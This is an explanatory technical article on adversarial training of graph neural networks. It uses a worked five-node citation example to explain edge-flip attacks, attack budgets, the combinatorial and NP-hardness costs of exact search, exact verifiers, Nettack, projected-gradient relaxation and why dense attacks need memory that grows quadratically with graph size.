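# Adversarial training of graph neural networks and the cost of finding worst-case edge changes

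## What does adversarial training mean for a graph neural network?

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join some pairs of them, such as papers and the citations between them, or bank customers and the payments between them. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining it with those of its neighbours. Small changes to the edges can change the model's predictions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections to several high-credit customers to evade a credit-scoring system.

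Adversarial training is a defence against changes of this kind. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, its numerical parameters, until the errors on the training data are small. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the permitted change to the data that increases the errors most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on the changed data. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) groups the methods for graphs by whether they change the node features, the edges, or both. Changes to the edges make the search hard, and a very small graph is enough to show why.

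### A graph of five nodes

Suppose five research papers form a chain, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. The graph's adjacency matrix is a five-by-five table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two papers and a 0 everywhere else, so row 3 is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it. In citation graphs, these usually record which words occur in the paper, but in this example each paper has a single feature, +1 for papers 1, 2 and 3 and −1 for papers 4 and 5. Papers 1 to 3 belong to topic A and the other two to topic B, but the training data give the topics of papers 3 and 5 only. Node classification is the task of predicting the missing topics.

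Real benchmarks have the same form. Cora, one of the standard ones, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, seven topics and 1,433 features per paper, and Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per topic. Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is one of many GNNs that work by message passing, as *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) points out. In one message-passing layer each node gathers the current representations of its neighbours and itself, adds them up with certain weightings, and puts the sum through a simple function. For the GCN the rule is

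$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \frac{W h_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\Big)$$

where $j$ runs over node $i$ and its neighbours, $h_j$ is the current representation of node $j$, $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$ plus one, $W$ holds the trainable weights, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero.

Suppose $W$ is 1, $\sigma$ is left out, and a positive score means topic A while a negative one means topic B. The score for paper 3 is the average of its own value and those of papers 2 and 4, (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33, which correctly gives topic A. Adding an edge between papers 3 and 5 changes the score to 1/4 + (1 − 1 − 1)/√12 = −0.04, which wrongly gives topic B.

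| Paper | True topic | Score on the original graph | Score with edge 3–5 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | A | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 3 | A | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| 4 | B | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| 5 | B | −0.91 | −0.38 |

One edge flip, which means inserting a missing edge or deleting an existing one, has changed four of the five scores. Papers 2 and 4 are not endpoints of the new edge, but their scores changed because the rule divides by the number of neighbours that papers 3 and 5 have, and those numbers have gone up.

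### The objective, and one round of training

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the goal of training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde G \in B(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\ y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's prediction for node $i$ is from the true label $y_i$, and the sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes. The maximum is the highest total loss over $B(G)$, the set of graphs an attacker is allowed to make from the clean graph $G$. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize this highest loss. Finding the maximum for fixed weights is called the inner search.

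With a limit of one flip, the inner search on the five papers is small enough to do by hand. The papers form ten pairs, so there are ten possible flips, four deletions and six insertions. With the usual logistic loss on papers 3 and 5, the clean graph has a total loss of 0.88. Inserting 3–5 raises the loss to 1.23, and no other flip raises it above 1.08. Inserting 3–5 is therefore the worst case, and the weight update uses the graph with that edge added. A gradient step of size 1 on this graph raises the single weight from 1 to only 1.13, compared with 1.40 on the clean graph, because a larger weight now makes the error on paper 3 worse.

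A model with one weight can't adapt much. A two-layer GCN on Cora with 16 hidden units has about 23,000 weights, and training can adjust them so that predictions depend less on the edges an attacker would choose. But once the weights change, a different edge flip may be the worst one, so the inner search has to start again at every step.

Gosch and colleagues train on the clean graph for the first ten passes, for stability. In every later pass, they attack the current model and take one gradient step on the perturbed graph. They then attack the updated model on the validation data and use the result to decide which version of the weights to keep. Each attack starts from the clean graph, whereas the earlier algorithm of Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, carries the perturbation over from one round to the next and refines it. Xu and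 colleagues describe their method as the first optimisation-based adversarial training for GNNs.

### What the attacker may change, and when

The objective depends on the choice of $B(G)$, which would ideally contain all graphs with the same meaning as the clean one. Nobody knows how to define that set formally, and natural measures of distance between graphs can be intractable to compute. Researchers therefore mostly count flips, as Günnemann explains in the chapter on robustness in the textbook *Graph Neural Networks*. A global budget limits the number of flips in the whole graph, while a local budget limits the number at each node, with each flip counting toward the budgets of both its endpoints.

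Xu and colleagues set only a global budget, typically 5% of the number of existing edges. On Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, Gosch and colleagues count 798 permitted changes at 5%, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours and most have fewer than three. An attacker can therefore use a large part of the 798 to replace whole neighbourhoods, and a paper with an entirely new set of citations may no longer belong to its old topic. Training a model to withstand such changes teaches it not to rely on edges at all.

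Gosch and colleagues add a local budget of half a node's neighbours, rounded down. Papers 1 and 5 have one neighbour each, so their budget is zero, which rules out the flip 3–5 and six others. Deleting 2–3 is the worst of the three remaining flips. It raises the loss to 0.99, but paper 3 narrowly keeps its correct label. Whether one flip can break the model on this graph therefore depends on the budget.

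Methods of counting edge changes also vary. An undirected edge occupies two cells of the adjacency matrix, so a formula that counts changed cells over the whole matrix counts each flip as two changes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) instead counts each pair of nodes once. No budget of either kind makes an attack realistic by itself. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that many attacks assume the freedom to rewire arbitrary edges, which a real adversary may lack.

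Attacks differ in timing as well as size. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model has trained on clean data, while in a poisoning attack the attacker changes it before the model trains on it. Ngo and colleagues test both with the same perturbed graph, measuring the existing model on it for evasion and retraining on it for poisoning.

Adversarial training targets evasion, so in its objective the attacker chooses the graph after seeing the weights. In poisoning the attacker chooses the graph first, and the two problems have different solutions. Xu and colleagues prove an inequality between them, which implies that an attacker who moves second can raise the training loss at least as much as one who moves first.

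It also matters whether the test nodes were present during training. In transductive learning, they are part of the training graph, with their features and edges but without their labels (papers 1, 2 and 4 in the example). In inductive learning, they arrive after training, like a sixth paper published next year that links to the old ones. Most of the standard citation benchmarks come from work on transductive learning, a setting that does not suit evasion attacks well. Günnemann regards poisoning as the more natural threat there, because no future data exist for an attacker to tamper with. Gosch and colleagues argue that studying evasion in the transductive setting undermines the evaluation, since a model can withstand every attack by memorising the clean graph.

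### How images differ

The formulation came to graphs from image classifiers, through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of images $x_i$, each with its own perturbation $\delta_i$ from a permitted set $S$, their objective amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\delta_i \in S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

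For images, the sum and the maximum are in the opposite order from the graph case, because the attacker can maximize the loss on each image separately. Each image has its own budget, typically a small amount by which each pixel may get lighter or darker, and changes to one image don't affect the others. The inner search therefore splits into many small searches that can run in parallel.

On a graph the maximum stands outside the sum, because all the predictions come from one shared graph. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a break with the assumption of independent examples on which adversarial training traditionally rests. Sharing one graph limits the attacker. Flipping 3–5 raises the loss on paper 3 most, while flipping 1–5 raises the loss on paper 5 most. If each paper could have its own worst graph, the losses would add up to 1.25, but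 a single flip on the shared graph reaches only 1.23. Sharing also makes the defender's computation harder, because the search has to consider each flip's effect on all the labelled nodes together and divide one budget among them.

An attacker can also alter a prediction without touching the node concerned, because a GCN with $k$ layers uses the features of nodes up to $k$ steps away. Günnemann calls this an indirect attack. If the five-paper model has a second layer, again with weight 1, inserting the edge 3–5 lowers the score of paper 1 from 0.893 to 0.875, although paper 1 is two steps from the nearer end of the new edge. The change is tiny here, but on a real graph an attacker can combine many such flips, and a search limited to the edges of the labelled nodes would miss them.

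Graphs also differ from images in the kind of change an attacker can make. A pixel can get slightly darker, so an algorithm can compute the direction in which the loss rises and take a small step that way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this repeatedly, moving the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as strong evidence that PGD solves the inner search well enough, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. An edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed in small steps. Xu and colleagues therefore use a relaxation that lets each flip take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, then turn the result back into whole edges by random sampling.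 How close the resulting attack comes to the worst real graph is a further question that doesn't arise with images.

A "small" change is also harder to define for a graph than for an image. A person can look at a perturbed picture of a stop sign and confirm that it still shows a stop sign, but nobody can check a graph of several thousand papers this way. The number of flipped edges therefore serves as a substitute for human judgement.

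### What "directly" could mean

Whether anyone can run adversarial training "directly" on a graph depends on how strictly we define the inner search. The strictest definition is an exact search, which checks every permitted graph, as in the ten-flip example, and becomes infeasible as the number of combinations grows. Adversarial training of image classifiers doesn't use exact search either, since PGD comes with no proof that it has found the maximum. A looser definition is dense gradient search, which runs PGD over every pair of nodes at once, as Xu and colleagues do. Gosch and colleagues seem to mean this when they write that only two earlier papers, both from Xu's group, "directly work on" the objective. A still looser definition is an approximate search, which applies gradients to a small random set of node pairs and partly redraws the set at each step. Gosch and colleagues train this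 way on larger graphs. All of these methods attack the current model again before each weight update. The term is sometimes used for training without these repeated attacks. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), it means adding structurally perturbed records of harmless network traffic to the training data.

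## How many edge changes would an exact search have to check?

The cost of an exact search is the number of permitted graphs times the cost of running the model on one of them. A graph with $n$ nodes has $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, and each pair is one possible flip. Making exactly $k$ flips means choosing $k$ of the $N$ pairs, so the number of graphs within a global budget of $b$ flips is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{b}\binom{N}{k}, \qquad N=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

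For the five papers, a budget of two flips permits 56 graphs: the clean graph, 10 with one flip and 45 with two. A local budget can shrink this number a lot. Gosch and colleagues use one that leaves only three possible flips. Any two of these share a paper that allows only one flip, so only four graphs remain, the clean graph and three with one flip each.

### The count on a real graph

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) attacks a version of Cora-ML with 2,810 papers and 7,981 citation links. The 2,810 papers form 3,946,645 pairs. The table shows how many sets of one, two and three flips exist, and how long it would take to try them all if each run of the model took one millisecond, a figure assumed only to give a sense of scale.

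| Number of flips | Anywhere in the graph | Deletions only | Only at one chosen paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 million (1.1 hours) | 7,981 (8 seconds) | 2,809 (3 seconds) |
| 2 | 7.8 trillion (247 years) | 32 million (9 hours) | 3.9 million (1.1 hours) |
| 3 | 10^19 (325 million years) | 85 billion (2.7 years) | 3.7 billion (43 days) |

A budget of 5% on this graph is 399 flips, or 798 cells of the adjacency matrix. There are about 10^1766 different sets of 399 flips. Faster computers would barely help. A machine a thousand times faster could check all pairs of flips in three months, but would need 325,000 years to check all sets of three.

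### One node or all nodes, deletions or insertions

Attacking one node is much easier than attacking all of them. An attacker who wants a single paper misclassified can change only that paper's links, which leaves 2,809 possible flips. Flips elsewhere can also change the prediction, but a two-layer GCN uses only nodes within two steps of the paper, so most existing edges don't affect the prediction. The inner search of adversarial training can't ignore so much of the graph, because it has to cover flips near every labelled node.

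Insertions enlarge the search far more than deletions because real graphs are sparse. Only 0.2% of the node pairs in Cora-ML are joined by an edge, so there are nearly 500 possible insertions for every possible deletion. Allowing only deletions reduces the number of possible sets of 399 flips from 10^1766 to about 10^686. Insertions can also expand the neighbourhood on which a node's prediction depends, which deletions can only shrink, because an insertion can connect that node to any other node in the graph and bring in the other node's neighbours too.

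Insertions tend to do more damage than deletions, so a search limited to deletions, though convenient, could miss the worst change. In the five-paper graph, the worst single flip is an insertion. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, found the same tendency on real citation graphs, where they could prove significantly more nodes safe from an attacker who only removes edges than from one who can also add them.

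### When a shortcut exists

A search can be easy even when it has a huge number of candidates. For example, navigation software quickly finds the shortest route through a road network without listing every possible route. Whether the worst-case edge flips can also be found without checking every candidate depends on the model and the kind of budget.

Bojchevski and Günnemann found one for a family of models in which a neural network first computes class scores for each node from its features alone. The final score of a node is a weighted average of all nodes' scores. The weights come from personalised PageRank, which is based on a random walk that starts at the node, follows edges, and at each step has a fixed probability of jumping back to the start. The more often the walk visits another node, the more that node's score counts. Edges have a direction, and the local budget limits how many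 outgoing edges of each node the attacker may change.

If there are only local budgets, policy iteration finds the exact worst case in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size). The algorithm works out how much each node is worth to the attacker as the next stop of the walk. At every node, it then makes the permitted flips that steer the walk toward more valuable stops, and it repeats both steps until nothing changes. This works because the choice at one node doesn't restrict the choice at another. In an undirected graph it would, since each flip uses up budget at both ends. Bojchevski and Günnemann needed only a few iterations and a few seconds for 10,000 modifiable edges. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) adapts the algorithm to attacks in which some flips use up more of the budget than others.

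They also used this exact search during training, with an attacker who could only delete edges. At the budget they trained on, the share of nodes they could prove robust rose by around 13%. Performance on clean data did not fall. On the citation graph Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss. So exact search during training is possible for at least one kind of graph model, under a restricted budget.

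The shortcut no longer works under a global budget, because all nodes share one limit on the number of flips. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the problem becomes NP-hard, i.e. at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof starts from Link Building, a known hard problem in which the owner of a web page may obtain a fixed number of new links and wants those that raise the page's PageRank most.

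The same proof also implies that the problem is W[1]-hard, so a small budget alone is unlikely to keep the search manageable on large graphs. Unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, the problem also has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is an algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as desired in running time that grows only polynomially with the precision. The proof uses a walk that starts at a random node, which amounts to averaging over all nodes, so it applies more directly to attacks against the whole graph than to attacks against one node.

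### Hardness for message-passing networks

Finding an optimal attack on an ordinary message-passing GNN is hard even when the target is a single prediction. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) prove that deciding whether some permitted set of edge flips changes a node's predicted class is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but solutions are easy to check. For models that sum or average the neighbours' values, this holds even for one fixed network. The proof relies on the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. When a node sums its neighbours' values, choosing its edges amounts to choosing which numbers to add.

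Other hardness claims concern narrower versions of the problem. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) considers an attacker who rewires only the target node, with limits on the number of flips and their total cost, and calls this NP-hard because it is a type of knapsack problem. The hardness must come from the costs or from some nonlinearity in the model. If a node's score were just the sum of its neighbours' values and every flip cost the same, the attacker could rank the flips and take the best ones.

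*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-hard to distort a node's neighbourhood as much as possible with a limited number of edge flips, even if the neighbourhood extends only two steps. The result is about a measure of distortion, not a particular model's loss.

All these proofs are about the worst case. Under the usual conjectures, they rule out a method that is fast on every graph, but many actual graphs could still be easy.

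### What exact verifiers can handle

An exact verifier is a program that either proves that no permitted change alters a prediction or finds a change that does. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents one called GNNev, which uses mixed-integer programming. It describes the network as equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each edge the attacker may flip, and uses a commercial solver to look for a solution in which a wrong class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If there is no solution, the prediction is safe.

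GNNev starts with only the last layer of the network and lets that layer's inputs take any values within precomputed bounds. If even this loose version has no solution, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and tries again. This saves a lot of computation because the number of nodes involved usually grows quickly with each layer.

The next table shows how many tasks Liu and colleagues solved with a limit of 300 seconds per task, using three-layer networks and allowing only edge deletions. For each task, they checked only whether one particular wrong class could overtake the predicted one. A task covers one node in Cora and CiteSeer, and one whole graph in the biochemical datasets MUTAG and ENZYMES.

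| Dataset | Nodes per graph | Tasks | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 2,708 | 2,708 | 2,708 | 2,708 | 2,708 |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 3,312 | 3,312 | 3,312 | 3,308 | 3,308 |
| MUTAG | 18 on average | 188 | 188 | 185 | 148 | 136 |
| ENZYMES | 33 on average | 600 | 600 | 495 | 152 | 210 |

Surprisingly, the tiny graphs are harder to verify. A paper in Cora has two incoming links on average, so only a few edges usually lie within three steps of it, and the verifier can ignore the rest. A molecule's predicted class depends on all its atoms, so the verifier has to consider the whole graph. The rise for ENZYMES at budget 10 probably comes from graphs that weren't robust, where the solver only had to find one successful attack, rather than from easier proofs. Only nine of the 210 solved graphs were robust.

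Lu and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solver with a tree search. Their tool, RobLight, computes upper and lower bounds on the class scores over all the graphs still under consideration. If the bounds settle the question, it stops. Otherwise, it picks an undecided edge and separately examines the graphs with and without that edge. In the worst case, the number of steps doubles with each modifiable edge. Growth was much slower on Cora, where they measured an exponent about 0.29 times the worst-case one for networks that sum over neighbours. At that rate, 60 modifiable edges would need about 200,000 steps rather than 2 × 10^18.

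For four-layer networks of this type, again with deletions only, RobLight solved 10,826 of 10,832 tasks on Cora, in 0.22 seconds on average, while GNNev solved 8,122. Lu and colleagues also computed exactly how many deletions each prediction can withstand. Of the 2,708 papers in Cora, 580 could change class after a single deletion, 1,447 were robust, and 17 were still undecided after ten minutes. GNNev keeps one advantage, since solvers of its type can produce a proof that others can check.

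Neither tool has been shown to handle unrestricted edge insertion on a citation graph. Liu and colleagues tested insertions, but they let the attacker choose only from randomly sampled missing edges, one per node in the large graphs and three per node in the small ones. They warn that the computation required grows quickly with the number of modifiable edges. Lu and colleagues allowed both insertions and deletions only on MUTAG and ENZYMES, with budgets of at most five. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) presents a newer verifier, GNNV, for changes to the numbers attached to nodes and edges, and leaves changes to the graph structure for future work.

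On citation graphs, a verifier checks one node at a time and may find a different worst graph for each, but adversarial training needs a single graph for all labelled nodes. Good results on individual nodes are therefore weak evidence that an exact inner search is feasible.

### Greedy search

Greedy search does not guarantee the exact maximum. It tries each possible edge flip, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and repeats from the changed graph until the budget runs out. For the five papers and a budget of two, it tries ten flips and then the remaining nine. It inserts edge 3–5 and then deletes edge 2–3, which raises the loss to 1.41. This happens to be the highest loss among all 56 graphs.

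Cases where greedy search fails are easy to find. Suppose the training data give the topics of papers 2 and 4 instead of 3 and 5, and each paper may take part in at most one flip. The best single flip is to insert edge 2–4, which damages both labelled papers at once. But then neither paper can take part in another flip, so the second flip has to be among papers 1, 3 and 5, where it can do little. Inserting 1–4 and 2–5 is better for the attacker, although neither is the best single flip.

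| Flips | Total loss | Score of paper 4 (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | −0.41 |
| Insert 2–4 | 1.08 | −0.06 |
| Insert 2–4 and 1–5 (greedy) | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| Insert 1–4 and 2–5 (best pair) | 1.17 | 0.04 |

The difference in loss is small, but only the best pair of edge changes shifts paper 4's predicted topic to the wrong one. Greedy search leaves the paper exactly on the decision boundary.

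For some problems, greedy search is guaranteed to get at least 63% of the best possible value. The guarantee requires that adding an item never hurts (monotonicity) and that each item adds less the more items are already there (submodularity). According to *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, neither property holds for the distortion of a node's neighbourhood. A GNN's classification loss has no such guarantee either, so it is hard to know how far a greedy attack falls short of the best possible attack on a large graph.

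Beam search improves the search with little extra computation by keeping the best few partial solutions at each step instead of one. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses it to look for edge changes that alter how often small patterns occur in a graph. In the example above, keeping two partial solutions is enough because inserting 1–4 is the second-best single flip, and adding 2–5 to it gives the best pair.

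Greedy search needs about $b \times N$ runs of the model. With 399 flips on Cora-ML, this is 1.6 billion runs, or 18 days at a millisecond each. That is far fewer than the 10^1766 candidates in an exact search, but it covers only one inner search, and training needs a new one after each weight update. The number of node pairs also grows with the square of the number of nodes. A graph of 170,000 nodes has 14 billion pairs, so choosing just the first flip would take more than five months at the same speed.

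### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues made greedy search practical for attacks on a single node. Their method, Nettack, doesn't run the real network for each candidate. It uses a simpler substitute, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers. The class scores of all nodes are then

$$\hat{A}^2 X W$$

where $X$ holds the node features and $W$ the trained weights. The matrix $\hat{A}$ holds the weightings of the GCN rule, with 0 for any two nodes that no edge joins.

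The product $XW$ doesn't change when the attacker flips edges, so Nettack computes it once. With $XW$ fixed, the target node's scores depend only on one row of $\hat{A}^2$, which is mostly zero because few nodes lie within two steps. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of this row in constant time after a flip, so Nettack needs little arithmetic to score each candidate. It also discards flips that would visibly change the distribution of the number of neighbours per node, which it can check in constant time.

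The total cost is of the order of

$$b\cdot a\cdot (n\,t + D)$$

where $a$ is the number of nodes the attacker controls and $t$ is the number of nodes within two steps of the target. $D$ is the number of features, which appears because Nettack can change features as well as edges. If the attacker controls only the target paper in Cora-ML and makes ten flips, Nettack scores about 28,000 candidate flips, compared with 39 million for a greedy search over the whole graph.

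The attack is approximate for two reasons. First, the best flips for the substitute may not be the best for the real network, although Zügner and colleagues found that the attacks still worked on ordinary GCNs and some quite different models trained on the changed graphs. Second, Nettack doesn't find the best set of flips even for the substitute. Removing the nonlinearity makes the scores linear in the features but not in the edges, because $\hat{A}$ is multiplied by itself, so the effect of one flip still depends on the others.

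Nettack is still used as a test, and Ngo and colleagues included it among their attacks in 2026. But Jin and colleagues judged in their 2020 review that it is too slow for large graphs. It also loses most of its speed advantage in the inner search of adversarial training, where every node can be an endpoint of a flip and every labelled node is a target. Nettack would have to score all $N$ pairs again for each flip, and update one row of $\hat{A}^2$ per labelled node each time. The relaxation that Xu and colleagues use avoids scoring pairs one by one, because a single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every flip.

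## Why does gradient search over edges need memory that grows with the square of the graph?

Choosing edge flips by gradient requires a slope of the loss for each candidate flip. A slope only makes sense for something that can change by small amounts, and a flip either happens or doesn't. Xu and colleagues overcame this obstacle in 2019. But the program also has to hold each candidate in memory to compute its slope, which still limits their method to graphs of some tens of thousands of nodes.

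### Fractional edges

Xu and colleagues give every pair of nodes $u$ and $v$ a variable $s_{uv}$, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 otherwise. The entries of the changed adjacency matrix are

$$A'_{uv} = A_{uv} + C_{uv}\,s_{uv}$$

where $C_{uv}$ is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. That makes ten variables for the five papers and 3.9 million for Cora-ML.

The relaxation lets each variable take any value from 0 to 1. If $s_{35}$ is 0.3, papers 3 and 5 share 30% of an edge. Each receives the other's value at 30% strength, and each counts the other as 0.3 of a neighbour. No real citation graph contains such an edge, but the GCN rule works with it unchanged, and the loss now varies smoothly with $s$. With the weights fixed, the search becomes

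$$\max_{s}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(A'(s))_i,\ y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{u<v} s_{uv}\le b,\quad 0\le s_{uv}\le 1$$

Each iteration $t$ moves all the variables in the direction that raises the loss, with step size $\eta_t$, and then brings them back within the budget:

$$a = s^{(t-1)} + \eta_t\,\nabla_s \ell, \qquad s^{(t)} = \Pi(a)$$

Xu and colleagues run 200 iterations with a step size of $200/\sqrt{t}$, which falls from 200 to about 14.

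### The projection, worked on the five papers

The projection $\Pi$ finds the permitted point closest to $a$. It first sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the total is then within the budget, nothing more is needed. Otherwise, it subtracts the same number $\mu$ from every entry of $a$ before cutting the values off at 0 and 1:

$$\Pi(a)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{clip}(a) & \text{if } \sum \mathrm{clip}(a)\le b\\[2pt] \mathrm{clip}(a-\mu),\ \text{with } \mu>0 \text{ such that } \sum \mathrm{clip}(a-\mu)=b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

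Suppose the attacker may make one flip in the five-paper graph, and the search starts from the clean graph with a step size of 2. Six of the ten flips have a positive gradient. The other four would lower the loss, so the projection sets them to 0.

| Flip | Gradient | After the step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 3–5 | 0.435 | 0.871 | 0.589 |
| Insert 1–5 | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.209 |
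| Insert 2–5 | 0.242 | 0.483 | 0.202 |
| Delete 2–3 | 0.070 | 0.139 | 0 |
| Delete 4–5 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Insert 2–4 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0 |

After the step, the positive values add up to 2.06, about twice the budget. Xu and colleagues find $\mu$ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the answer. Here $\mu$ lies between 0, which leaves too much when subtracted, and 0.871, which leaves nothing. Subtracting the midpoint, 0.435, leaves a total of 0.54, which is too little. The next midpoint, 0.218, leaves 1.19, which is too much, and 0.327 leaves 0.86. The interval closes in on 0.281, where the total is exactly 1. Twenty halvings narrow it to a millionth of its original width, so the projection takes only a small number of passes over the variables.

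The gradient correctly identifies inserting edge 3–5 as the worst single change. A few more steps of the same size move the whole budget to that edge.

### Back to whole edges

On a larger graph, the search usually ends with many fractional values, but the attacker needs a graph in which each edge is either present or absent. Xu and colleagues treat each value as the probability of making that flip. They draw 20 random graphs using these probabilities, discard those that exceed the budget, and keep the one that causes the most misclassifications.

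If the search on the five papers stopped after the first step, 77% of the draws would stay within the budget, and 37% would contain only the insertion of edge 3–5. The chance that none of the 20 draws consists of this insertion alone is about 0.01%. When the budget is hundreds of flips and the search has used all of it, roughly half of the draws exceed the budget.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, changed this step slightly by making the first candidate the $b$ flips with the highest values instead of a random sample, so at least one candidate always meets the budget. They also recommend monitoring how much the rounding changes the result, because a high loss on a graph with fractional edges doesn't guarantee a high loss on the real graph drawn from it.

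### How good is the attack?

When allowed to change 5% of the edges, the attack of Xu and colleagues raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack that uses gradients to choose one flip at a time raised it to 25.2%. DICE, which randomly deletes edges within classes and inserts edges between them, raised it to 18.9%. The attacks ranked in the same order on Citeseer, where they raised the error rate from 28.9% to 36.0%, 34.6% and 29.8%, respectively.

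Dense PGD does not always beat greedy search. When Geisler and colleagues compared the two on Cora-ML with a 10% budget, the greedy attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.1%, and dense PGD reduced it to 66.2%. They had first chosen a suitable loss for each attack. This choice matters a lot because the usual cross-entropy loss keeps rising as a wrong prediction gets worse, so the attacker can spend much of the budget on nodes the model already misclassifies. The loss they chose for PGD concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary. On Citeseer, with the same budget, dense PGD left a GCN with 64.3% accuracy using cross-entropy and 59.4% using the alternative. An inner search can therefore fall well short of the worst case even when it has a gradient for every pair of nodes.

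### Why missing edges take up memory

An ordinary GNN stores a list of the existing edges, so it does no computation for most pairs of nodes. In each layer, it sends one message in each direction along every edge, and each node also sends a message to itself. With $n$ nodes, $m$ edges and $d$ numbers per message, the work in a layer is proportional to $(2m+n)d$. A dense implementation multiplies by the whole adjacency matrix, including the zeros, so its work is proportional to $n^2 d$. On Cora-ML, the sparse version uses 18,772 matrix entries and the dense version uses 7.9 million, about 420 times as many.

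The zeros contribute nothing to a prediction, so a program can leave them out without changing the result, but they are the edges an attacker could insert. Software for training neural networks computes gradients by working backwards through the calculation, and it returns a gradient only for numbers that took part. If the program stores the five-paper graph as a list of four edges, it gets four gradients, one for each possible deletion. The largest is 0.070, for deleting 2–3. The loss has a slope of 0.435 for inserting 3–5, but the program doesn't return it because that pair isn't in the list.

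Adding every missing edge to the list with a weight of zero would make the list as long as the full matrix. Geisler and colleagues conclude that there is no trivial way to make the existing attacks sparse, because the program can obtain an edge's gradient only if the edge appears explicitly. In their comparison, a GCN's memory and time grow in proportion to the number of edges, while dense PGD's memory grows with $n^2$ and its time with $n^2$ times the number of iterations.

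Xu and colleagues store only one variable per pair of nodes, which halves the number of variables in an undirected graph, but that number still grows with the square of the number of nodes.

### From megabytes to petabytes

The next table gives the sizes that Geisler and colleagues calculated for five graphs. A full matrix takes 4 bytes per entry. A sparse one takes 20 bytes per stored entry, 16 for its position and 4 for its value. The Products graph links items that customers buy together, and the other four are citation graphs.

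The last column shows the estimated memory for a whole attack. Geisler and colleagues report about 20 GB for a dense attack on PubMed, and the other figures scale this in proportion to the square of the number of nodes.

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Existing edges only | Dense attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,300 | 43.88 MB | 94.30 kB | 0.6 GB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB | 20 GB |
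| arXiv | 169,300 | 114.71 GB | 23.32 MB | 1.5 TB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 23.99 TB | 2.47 GB | 310 TB |
| Papers 100M | 111.1 million | 49.34 PB | 32.31 GB | 630 PB |

The attack on PubMed needs about 13 times as much memory as the full matrix, probably because the program also stores the variables, the changed matrix, its normalised version and the gradients of all of these, each as large as the full matrix. For the arXiv graph, the matrix alone needs more than three times the memory of the 32 GB graphics card that Geisler and colleagues used for their largest GCN experiments.

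A GPU with four times the memory can handle only twice as many nodes. If 20 GB is enough for PubMed, which has about 19,700 nodes, 80 GB would be enough for about 39,000.

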